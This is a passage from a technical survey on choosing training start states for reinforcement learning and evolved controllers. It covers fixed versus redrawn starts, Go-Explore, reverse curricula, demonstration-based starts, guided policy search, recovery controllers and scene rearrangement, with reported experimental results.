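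If the sample of starts is large enough that every controller's score on it is within ε of its true average, the controller with the highest score on the sample has a true average at most 2ε below that of the best available controller. The gap can reach 2ε because the chosen controller's score may be too high by ε and the best controller's too low by ε.

Ng and Jordan prove that, for controllers that choose between two actions, the number of scenarios needed grows only polynomially with the complexity of the set of controllers, the accuracy required and the effective length of an episode. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of states at which the controllers in the set can produce every possible combination of actions. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states in the system or on how complicated its physics is.

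The theorem doesn't give an actual number, but a simpler case does. For N controllers with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies one of the two kinds of race, shows that it is enough to have

m = ln(2N / δ) / (2ε²)

scenarios, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a choice between 65,536 controllers needs about 3,000 scenarios. The networks in the 2017 experiments had 171 adjustable numbers of eight bits each, so there were 2¹³⁶⁸ possible networks, and the formula asks for about 190,000 scenarios. In practice, 200 did about as well as any other fixed number. The formula is therefore much too cautious for choosing a sample size, but it does show why larger networks need larger samples.

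Ng and Jordan also show how a fixed sample can mislead. In their example, every action is equally likely to win or lose 1 point, so each averages zero. The random number in the scenario determines whether an action wins, and each action loses on a different half of the possible numbers. With infinitely many actions, any finite sample has some action that wins in every scenario. That action scores 1 on the sample, although its true average is still zero. To restore the guarantee for infinitely many actions, they assume, among other things, that the next state and the reward change smoothly and that the controllers can produce only a limited variety of movements.

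In Ng and Jordan's main experiment, a simulated bicycle had to reach a goal 1 km away. Thirty scenarios were enough to train the controller, which had only 30 weights. Ng and Jordan repeated the training ten times and tested each controller on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 km, whereas the controllers in an earlier study typically rode about 7 km to reach the goal. The fixed scenarios may not explain the whole improvement, because the new controllers could also steer more finely than the earlier ones, which had to choose from a short list of actions.

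### How often to redraw the starts

If the starts never change, evolution can keep improving controllers in ways that help only with those starts. Strens and Moore found this kind of overfitting with PEGASUS in their 2002 tests on the car in the valley and a pursuit game. An earlier version of their work, *Direct Policy Search Using Paired Statistical Tests*, reports that changing the scenarios during learning is one way to generalise better.

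In the 2017 experiments, with the best settings for each interval, controllers scored 658.7 when the conditions never changed, 709.5 when they changed every generation and 760.2 when they changed every 100 generations. The differences were statistically significant, and changing the conditions every 100 generations still gave the highest score when Milano and colleagues doubled the number of episodes to 100 million.

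They then tried eight other intervals, from 10 to 5,000 generations, with 50 episodes per controller. Intervals of 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 generations did not differ significantly, and all five did better than longer intervals, redrawing the starts every generation, or never redrawing them. The exact interval doesn't seem to matter much within that range, though with only ten runs per interval, they could have missed small differences.

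Milano and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that redrawing sometimes produces a set of conditions from which evolution learns especially fast, and found no such sets. They took populations at three stages of evolution and let copies of each evolve for another 500 generations in 100 different sets of conditions. At the two earlier stages, the populations improved by similar amounts in every set. At the last stage, the changes were about a tenth as large, and most sets still led to improvement.

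Their explanation is that evolution needs both change and stability. New conditions alter how existing controllers behave, so different ones perform best. The conditions must then stay the same long enough for mutations that suit them to appear and be selected. There isn't enough time for this when new conditions are drawn every generation, and a population that has settled is disturbed less if the conditions never change.

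To test this, they compared the best controller with its ancestor from 100 generations earlier on 729 conditions, and counted the conditions where only one of them succeeded. This number was highest when the training conditions changed every 100 generations, which was also when the networks' genes changed fastest. Controllers from runs with more change tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.52 for behaviour and 0.53 for genes. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a population improving quickly for any other reason will also change quickly.

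Redrawing the starts less often also means retesting parents less often. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 100-generation interval also gave the best results when every run lasted 5,000 generations, however many tests that took.

The 2019 results show that the best interval depends on the algorithm. All the controllers in this table had 20 episodes each.

| Method | Never redrawn | Every 100 generations | Every 50 | Every 25 | Every 10 | Every generation |
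|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 0.521 | 0.536 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.567 |
| CMA-ES | 0.364 | 0.510 | 0.549 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| sNES | 0.325 | 0.376 | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.442 | 0.483 |
| SSS | 0.043 | 0.269 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.335 | 0.151 |
| NEAT | 0.174 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.166 |

SSS, which resembles the method in the 2017 study, again did best with moderate intervals, as did CMA-ES. sNES did best with new starts every generation. The interval made little difference to xNES and no clear difference to NEAT.

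The xNES result also helps explain the 2018 double-pole experiments, where xNES scored 0.220 on the long-pole task after training on eight fixed starts and 0.520 after training on random ones. Here it scored 0.521 with 20 fixed starts, drawn once from the full range. Much of the earlier failure may have come from having so few starts, none of which combined several disturbances, rather than from keeping them fixed. The comparison is rough, because the two studies had different budgets and chose their final controllers differently. The SSS scores are also evidence against this explanation, since SSS scored 0.247 with the eight fixed starts in 2018 and only 0.043 with the 20 here.

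A fixed sample of starts is a reasonable choice for a controller with few adjustable numbers, such as the bicycle controller, or for an optimiser that needs a score without random fluctuations. Episodes must also take little enough compute to run each controller from a large sample. For a larger network with only a few dozen episodes per controller, it is safer to redraw the starts every 10 to 100 generations, or every generation with xNES or sNES. In both cases, competing candidates should run from the same starts.

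If the starts change too rarely, the training score keeps rising while the score on a separate set of starts levels off or falls. Changing them too often makes the best candidate's fitness jump up and down each time new starts are drawn, and waiting longer between changes then improves the score on the separate set.

### The algorithm

An algorithm that carries good controllers over from one generation to the next has to retest them whenever the starts change. Otherwise lucky scores persist, as they did when SSS was combined with hill climbing.

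CMA-ES avoids this problem because it doesn't carry any individual controller over from one batch to the next. It draws a batch of networks from a probability distribution over the weights, ranks them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards a weighted average of the better ones. It also stretches the distribution in directions that have led to improvement. A network that ranks highly by luck affects only one step, and the other good networks in the batch dilute its influence.

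When each method used its best settings on the pole task, CMA-ES and xNES did best, sNES came next, and SSS and NEAT were last. CMA-ES and xNES also did best at car racing. In the swarm task, the best methods were CMA-ES, xNES and sNES.

Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest two reasons. Methods of this kind combine information from many generations, and so from many sets of starts. These methods also favour networks that still work when their weights change slightly, and such networks may cope better with changed conditions too. The experiments didn't separate these explanations. NEAT ran with its developers' recommended settings rather than settings tuned for these tasks, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

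In the car-racing task, controllers had about 200 simulated seconds to drive as far as possible, with penalties for leaving the track or spinning. Each controller drove three episodes, and the starting positions changed every 20 generations. CMA-ES's best controller scored 5,078, against 4,659 for Inferno, the best human-written driver available in the simulator. The best controllers from xNES, sNES and SSS also beat Inferno, but NEAT's best, at 4,581, did not. Inferno had a full description of the circuit and calculated a racing line in advance, whereas the evolved controllers received information only about the current and next sections.

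In the swarm task, ten identical robots collected food in a square arena and brought it to a nest. They had to return often because their energy lasted only ten seconds away from the nest. Each controller ran six episodes, with the nest in a random place and the robots scattered around it. In the most common solution, the robots drove in a loop that passed through the nest and slowly swung around the arena. In another, one or more robots stayed at the nest as a beacon for the rest. The best robots managed one of these strategies in every trial.

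The results on both tasks show that a few varied episodes per controller can be enough to produce good controllers for more complex tasks. Neither task had a comparison group trained from fixed starts, so the results don't measure how much randomising the starts helps.

### Picking the final controller

The controller with the highest training score in a run often just had an easy set of starts. Choosing the best controller from the last generation is also risky, because performance can fall when the starts keep changing. For each algorithm except NEAT, the best controller usually appeared late in the run, but in a fair number of runs it appeared in the middle or near the beginning.

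Pagliuca and Nolfi therefore test each generation's best controller on a separate set of starts, which stays the same throughout the run, and keep the one that scores highest. In the pole task, this set had 500 starts.

Post-evaluation can take up a large share of the episodes. CMA-ES would test about 19 networks per generation for a controller of this size, by the default formula that Heidrich-Meisner and Igel give. At 20 episodes each, that is 380 training episodes, compared with 500 for post-evaluation, which therefore uses more than half of the total. With one training episode per network, the share is about 96 per cent, which may partly explain why single episodes did so badly in the 2019 experiments. Post-evaluating the best network only every tenth generation would reduce the share to about 12 per cent at 20 episodes each, but could miss the best controller.

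The winner's score on the selection starts is also slightly too high, because choosing the best of thousands of scores favours controllers that happen to suit those 500 starts. The 2019 study reports scores from the same starts it used to choose the winners. A fair estimate needs a third set of starts, used only once.

### Fresh starts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single controller, so there are no rival candidates to share starts. The common approach is to run many simulators in parallel and draw a new start for every episode. Each update then averages over experience from many starts, and adding simulators reduces the noise much as adding episodes does in evolution.

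In a recent example, Yin and colleagues used PPO to train a robot arm to perform tasks such as inserting a peg or screwing a leg into a table. Before training, they built four collections of starts: the gripper away from the object, close to it, holding it in mid-air, and touching it near the goal. Every episode began from a start drawn at random from the combined collection.

Many of these starts would never occur at the beginning of the real task, but they help PPO find the goal. An arm that starts with the peg half inserted soon earns the reward for success, and PPO can then learn to reach such states from further away. Every test attempt started with the gripper away from the object. In simulation, the controllers inserted the peg in 95.0 per cent of attempts, attached the leg in 93.9 per cent and inserted a drawer in 89.6 per cent.

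The three methods compared with this one each had 100 successful demonstrations to learn from. They made some progress when the object always started within a 2 cm square, but struggled when it could start anywhere in an area of 40 by 30 cm. The methods also differed in their rewards and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of starts.

Two further experiments on the table leg each changed one setting. When the starts included a narrower range of grasps, the controller learned more slowly and succeeded less often. With fewer simulators, it learned to finish the task from near the goal but not to perform the whole task. An average success rate over all training starts could hide this failure, so success is worth recording separately for each kind of start.

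If all the simulators restart their episodes together and each update uses only a short stretch of experience, one update may contain mostly early states and the next mostly late ones. Yin and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found that staggering the restarts improves training. Staggering leaves the start distribution unchanged, so it doesn't help a controller reach states it rarely visits.

Other recent work chooses the most informative starts instead of drawing them uniformly. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, trained a controller to cross a narrow passage between pits of lava. Their program started each episode from a state in an expert's demonstrations and gave that state the weight

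w = (H − L) / H,

where H is the time limit of 500 steps and L is the length of the episode. If the controller fell into the lava after 50 steps, the weight is 0.9, and if it lasted 450 steps, 0.1. The program also adjusts the weights of similar states, and a minimum weight keeps every start in use.

The controller learned much faster this way than with uniform draws from the demonstrations, or with draws that at first favoured states near the goal. It also did better from a different set of test starts. Another version calculated the weights once, from a random controller's behaviour, and never updated them. Its controller learned even faster at first but later became less robust, because the starts that had been hard for a random controller were no longer the ones that needed practice.

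The method needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and Mehra and colleagues tested it on only one maze, with 25 runs. On other tasks, a start from which no controller can succeed could waste training time, because it always leads to a short episode and so keeps a high weight. Starting episodes from states in an expert's successful demonstrations largely avoids this, since the expert reached the goal from those states.

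Drawing starts uniformly worked well for the robot arms but poorly in the maze. The arm controllers trained in many parallel simulators, whereas the maze controller had only 300,000 steps of experience. Choosing starts carefully may therefore matter most when experience is scarce, though the tasks and algorithms also differed.

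## Training from one start first and widening the range later

Random starts help in training only if the controller sometimes earns a reward from them. In pole balancing it always does, because every step without a failure adds to the score. But many robot tasks give a reward only on completion. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a simulated arm to insert and turn a key, starting from random positions up to 40 cm from the keyhole. The arm succeeded in only about 2 per cent of tests, and in those the key started very close to its goal.

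The alternative is to learn the task from one start, or from easy ones, and widen the range of starts afterwards. These methods are meant both to find a reward that random actions almost never reach and to make the controller cope with unfamiliar starts, but a method can achieve the first without the second.

### The case for a fixed start

Training from a fixed start usually takes fewer episodes, as the pole-balancing comparisons showed, and it also lets a program search for a solution piece by piece. Suppose a task needs 20 correct actions in a row, with two choices each time and a reward only at the end. Random play gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If the simulator always begins in the same state and behaves the same way, a program can save the state after ten correct actions and continue from there. Each half then takes about 1,000 attempts, if the program can recognise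 that the halfway state is worth saving. If the start changed every time, the first ten actions might have to change too.

In *Go-Explore* (2019), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argue that training from one repeatable start first is legitimate when only the finished controller has to withstand randomness. Most robot learning happens in simulators, which programmers can make repeatable. A controller that has to learn on a physical robot can't be trained this way.

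### Go-Explore's two phases

Ecoffet and colleagues tested the idea on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, cross a rope and jump over a skull to collect the first key. Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

The first phase of Go-Explore looks for a high-scoring sequence of actions and uses no neural network. It keeps an archive of "cells", which are groups of similar states. In the version without game-specific knowledge, the program shrinks each picture to 11 by 8 grey squares with a few brightness levels, and pictures that then look identical belong to the same cell. The archive begins with only the start state, and the program repeats four steps:

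1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring the more promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Restore the simulator to the state saved for that cell.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, with a 95 per cent chance of repeating the previous action each time, so that the player keeps going in one direction for a while.
4. Save every new cell, along with the simulator's state, the score and the actions that led there from the start. If a new route to a known cell has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old route.

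This produces only an open-loop sequence. The second phase, "robustification", uses the sequence to train a neural network that responds to what is on the screen. It uses the method from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). PPO first trains the network from a state near the end of the sequence. Once the network scores at least as much from there as the sequence did, the program moves the start slightly earlier, and repeats this until the network can play from the beginning. This phase includes sticky actions and random delays throughout. The network doesn't have to copy the sequence, so it can find better ways to play.

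In the 2019 experiments, 57 of 100 searches solved the first level. Training in the second phase succeeded in only 40 per cent of attempts from one sequence, but in all five attempts from ten sequences found by different searches. The five resulting controllers averaged 43,763 points with sticky actions and delays. Each took about 2.4 days to train, whereas a search took about 11 hours to solve the first level.

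In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) applied an improved version to 11 difficult Atari games. The table gives the scores before and after the second phase (in *Skiing*, closer to zero is better).

| Game | Best sequence, no randomness | Trained controller, sticky actions | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Berzerk* | 131,216 | 197,376 | 2,630 |
| *Bowling* | 247 | 260 | 160 |
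| *Centipede* | 613,815 | 1,422,628 | 12,017 |
| *Freeway* | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| *Gravitar* | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 24,758 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall* | 6,945 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| *Private Eye* | 60,529 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| *Skiing* | −4,242 | −3,660 | −4,336 |
| *Solaris* | 20,306 | 19,671 | 12,326 |
| *Venture* | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

The two score columns come from different versions of each game, so the difference between them doesn't measure what the second phase added. The first is the average of the highest scores found by 50 searches of the repeatable game. The second is the average score of five controllers, each tested for 1,000 episodes with sticky actions. Each controller learned from ten sequences and could follow the best of them, which partly explains why seven of the scores rose. Replaying the sequences with sticky actions would give a fairer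 "before" score.

The controllers reached distant rewards and learned to correct small deviations on the way. These tests don't show whether they could play from an arbitrary room with an arbitrary set of keys, which would be a much harder test.

Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO alone never found a reward in a billion frames. With Go-Explore, 198 of 200 runs produced a controller whose success rate stayed above 98.5 per cent.

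### Where the second phase fails

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues could not train a controller from their full-length *Pitfall* sequences. They suspect this was because many places in the game look the same but need different actions. A player who remembers the route can tell them apart, but training that starts in the middle of the game doesn't give the network a memory of the earlier rooms. Training did succeed with sequences half as long, and the resulting controllers averaged 59,494 points.

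A search in a repeatable simulator can also find solutions that work only by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that must cross a busy road. If the traffic is identical every time, the search will find a way to dodge every car and will select it over a footbridge because the route is shorter. No controller could cross reliably that way in random traffic, so the second phase would fail. Giving the second phase more sequences would help if some of them used the bridge.

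A variant in the 2020 work avoids the problem by keeping the randomness on during the search. It trains a network to travel to whichever cell the program selects, so it doesn't need a simulator that can restore saved states. With game-specific knowledge, this variant averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 1,731,645 for the two-phase version, although its scores were still rising when training ended.

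### Working backwards from the goal

If the experimenter knows what the finished task looks like, training can begin from that state. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces this idea to early work by Asada on "learning from easy missions", in which training began near the goal and the start was gradually moved further away.

Florensa and colleagues automated the choice of starts. Their program begins with a single state in which the task is complete, such as the key turned in its lock. It takes random actions from there for up to 50 steps and uses the states it passes through as starts. After a few rounds of training, it keeps only the starts from which the controller succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and takes random actions from those to find the next set. Each round also includes 100 starts from earlier rounds, so that the controller can still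 succeed from them.

The lower limit on success rate removes starts from which the controller never succeeds. Using random actions to reach new starts also helps keep them physically possible, because choosing joint angles at random would often put part of the arm inside another object.

Controllers trained this way reached the goal from a wide range of distant starts, both in the key task and in a second task, where the arm had to place a ring over a peg. Controllers trained on random starts from the whole range succeeded about 10 per cent of the time in the ring task. The ring was already on the peg in about 14 per cent of the available test starts, so these controllers probably failed even from some of the easiest positions.

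The method achieved both aims here because the starts spread until they covered the whole range in the test. But the program generated the test starts much as it had the training starts, by taking random actions from the goal. Every start also had zero velocity, so the results don't show how well the controllers would work if the arm was already moving.

The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and a task that random actions can undo. If the goal is two parts snapped permanently together, random actions can't separate them, so the program will never reach the starts where they are apart.

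### Starting along a demonstration

Salimans and Chen took their starting states from a demonstration instead. They recorded about 15 minutes of *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and began training near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20 per cent of episodes matched or beat the demonstration's score for the rest of the game, the program moved the start earlier. Moving the start on a fixed schedule worked less well on difficult games.

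Experiments on a simple test problem confirmed that training time grew exponentially with the number of correct actions needed when every episode started at the beginning, but only quadratically when the starting point was moved backwards during training. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the final controller scored 74,500, slightly more than the demonstration's 71,500.

The agent's score fell to about 10,000 on average when Salimans and Chen added sticky actions, and to 8,400 when they replaced 1 per cent of its actions with random ones. It had learned to reach a very distant reward, but not to cope with the unfamiliar states that small disturbances cause. Such disturbances also lower human players' scores, though by less, according to Salimans and Chen.

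Delays of up to 30 steps at the beginning did little harm, and most episodes still scored at least as high as the demonstration. A test that varied the start only by adding such delays would have made the controller look robust.

The starting point moved through the whole game during training, but always along one path, and ended at the game's usual beginning. The controller therefore had little practice in states away from that path. The Go-Explore controllers learned in the same backward order but trained with sticky actions, and they averaged 43,763 in tests that also used sticky actions. They also learned from ten sequences, so the added randomness may not explain all of the difference.

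In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements. Throughout training, they began each episode at a random moment in the recording. A character learning a backflip could therefore practise the landing before it had mastered the take-off. When every episode began at the start of the movement, the character learned to hop backwards instead of flipping.

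### Favouring the starts a controller finds hard

Milano and Nolfi (2021), in *Automated curriculum learning for embodied agents a neuroevolutionary approach*, instead covered the full range of starts from the beginning, then gave more practice on the difficult ones. Their main test was the long-pole task, where five possible values for each of the six variables give 5⁶ = 15,625 starts.

For the first tenth of training, the program chose starts at random. After that, it rated each start by how well recent controllers had done from it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and divided the scale into as many bands as each controller had episodes. Every controller ran from one randomly chosen start in each band. With ten episodes and a cubic rule, the upper limits of the bands are

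0.1³, 0.2³, 0.3³, … , 1³.

The fifth limit is 0.5³ = 0.125, so half of the episodes use starts where recent controllers scored below 0.125. If a band is empty, the program uses the nearest non-empty band.

Milano and Nolfi ran evolution ten times with each rule and tested the best controllers on 1,000 random starts. The cubic rule did significantly better than drawing starts at random. Bands of equal width, which don't favour difficult starts, also did better than random drawing, but by less. Part of the benefit therefore came from giving every candidate a similar mix of easy and hard starts.

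This is direct evidence of better performance from varied starts, but the method would help little in finding a distant reward, because the program can't rank starts by difficulty if they all score zero. The rule also keeps returning to hopeless starts, which Florensa and colleagues' lower limit would remove. That may matter less in pole balancing, where a controller that lasts 30 steps instead of 20 still scores higher.

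The number of starts to rate grows exponentially with the number of variables. With five values for each of 12 variables, there would be about 244 million starts. Milano and Nolfi suggest training a second network to predict how difficult a start will be, so that the program doesn't have to try every start.

### Combining controllers from several starts

Training from a fixed start is easier, so another approach is to train a simple controller for each of several starts and then combine them. Guided policy search does this in two alternating stages. The first improves each simple controller using a linear model of how the robot moves near that controller's usual path. The second trains one neural network to reproduce the actions of all these controllers.

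The standard method has to return the robot repeatedly to exactly the same starts. Montgomery, Ajay and colleagues (2016), in *Reset-Free Guided Policy Search*, removed this requirement. They ran the current network from whatever start came up, grouped similar episodes, and fitted a linear model to each group. They then used these models to work out a better simple controller for each episode, and trained the network on the results.

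In simulation, this method learned to reach for a target in 600 episodes and to insert a peg in 480 to 800, depending on how widely the hole's position varied. A standard policy gradient method needed far more episodes. Montgomery and colleagues also trained a real robot to slide the claw of a toy hammer under a nail placed anywhere in a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box. The network trained on random positions learned faster and did better at test positions than one trained on nine fixed positions with the same number of episodes.

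The two methods also differed in how they built the simple controllers, so the random positions may not explain the whole improvement. Montgomery and colleagues say the main benefit is being able to train without exact resets, rather than better generalisation. In their second task, a person put a block down by hand before each attempt, so the standard method couldn't run.

### A second controller for recovery

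The main controller may not need a wider range if something else can bring the system back to familiar states. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for walking robots. The main controller acts while the robot stays within a set distance of its normal standing posture. Beyond that distance, a separate recovery controller takes over and steers the robot back. The permitted distance grows during training, and the recovery controller remains in use afterwards.

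Switching between controllers complicates learning because the main controller shouldn't get credit for actions it didn't choose. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient only from steps where the main controller chose the action, but use the return from the whole episode. They prove that this gives the correct gradient on average for the combined system.

Tests on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each, compared the method with ordinary PPO. It reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 for HalfCheetah, 43 for Ant and 21 for the four-legged Go1, with final rewards that were as good or better. These figures depend on already having a working recovery controller, and they measure falls during training rather than success from unfamiliar starts.

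Recovery was least reliable for Ant, where 8.7 per cent of attempts ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate for HalfCheetah. If failures are independent, a robot that needs five recoveries in an episode has about a 37 per cent chance of falling at least once. The main controller still reached the target reward in all ten Ant runs, while none of the five methods in the main comparison reached it in any run.

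The recovery controller now has to handle the awkward states, so it needs training and testing from a wide range of starts. Its task may be easier to learn, since it only has to return the robot to one posture.

### Rearranging the scene first

A robot arm can sometimes change its starting conditions before it begins the task. Dai, Keyser and Losey (2025), in *Prepare Before You Act*, trained an arm to tidy a scene until it resembled the ones its main controller had learned from. For example, if a box hid the cup the arm had to pick up, the arm moved the box first.

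Their system, ReSET, learned from videos of people rearranging objects. One network estimates whether the scene is ready, on the assumption that later frames in a video show easier scenes than earlier ones. If the scene isn't ready, a second network predicts how a person would move the objects, and a third turns the prediction into a lift, a push or pull, or a rotation. The system then checks again and hands over to the main controller when the scene is ready.

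Dai and colleagues tested ReSET on four tasks with a real arm, using 15 scenes per task, about 80 per cent of which differed from the training scenes. It succeeded more often on every task than the same kind of main controller acting alone. Without rearrangement, that controller needed at least 70 demonstrations per task to do as well as ReSET with 20. With only 15 scenes, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so small differences on a single task could be due to chance.

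The time saving is also smaller when ReSET's own 20 demonstrations are counted. Dai and colleagues compare at least an hour of demonstrations with 10 minutes of human videos and 20 minutes of general robot practice. ReSET's demonstrations would add about 17 minutes at the same pace. The saving is larger if several tasks share the robot practice.

Rearranging a scene can make it more uniform without making the task easier. Dai and colleagues give the example of always moving the target to the same place behind a box, where the robot still can't see it. A simpler version of their system, which matched each scene to a recorded robot action, consistently failed when objects were slightly out of place. The part that rearranges the scene can therefore have the same weakness as the controller it is meant to help.

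### Which method suits which system

Running an untrained controller from about 1,000 random starts can help in choosing a training method. If the controller scores higher in episodes where it does better, as in pole balancing, training from randomised starts can begin at once, and favouring hard starts may improve it. If no episode earns any reward, the true success rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, and training should begin from easier starts.

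When the simulator can restart from any state, working backwards from the goal suits tasks that random actions can undo. A demonstration is more useful when random actions can't undo the task, or when the route to the reward is long and must be followed exactly. Go-Explore needs neither a goal state nor a demonstration, only a way to save and restore states it has already visited. Training along a demonstration or a Go-Explore sequence ends at a single start, so a controller that must handle many starts then needs training from starts across the whole intended range. The gradual widening of object positions in the 2026 one-demonstration study is an example.

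A physical robot usually can't restart from an arbitrary state. Reset-free guided policy search suits such robots if linear models describe their movements well over short stretches. The Go-Explore variant that travels to its chosen cells also avoids restoring states, but it needs far more experience than most physical robots could collect.

If the finished system can return to a known state, a main controller trained from a narrow range of starts may be enough. A robot that can regain its posture before it falls can use a recovery controller, and one that has time to move objects can rearrange the scene first. The experimenter should then test the whole system from varied starts and count failed recoveries as failures. A cart with a falling pole has no time for a separate preparation stage, so its controller must balance the pole from wherever it starts.
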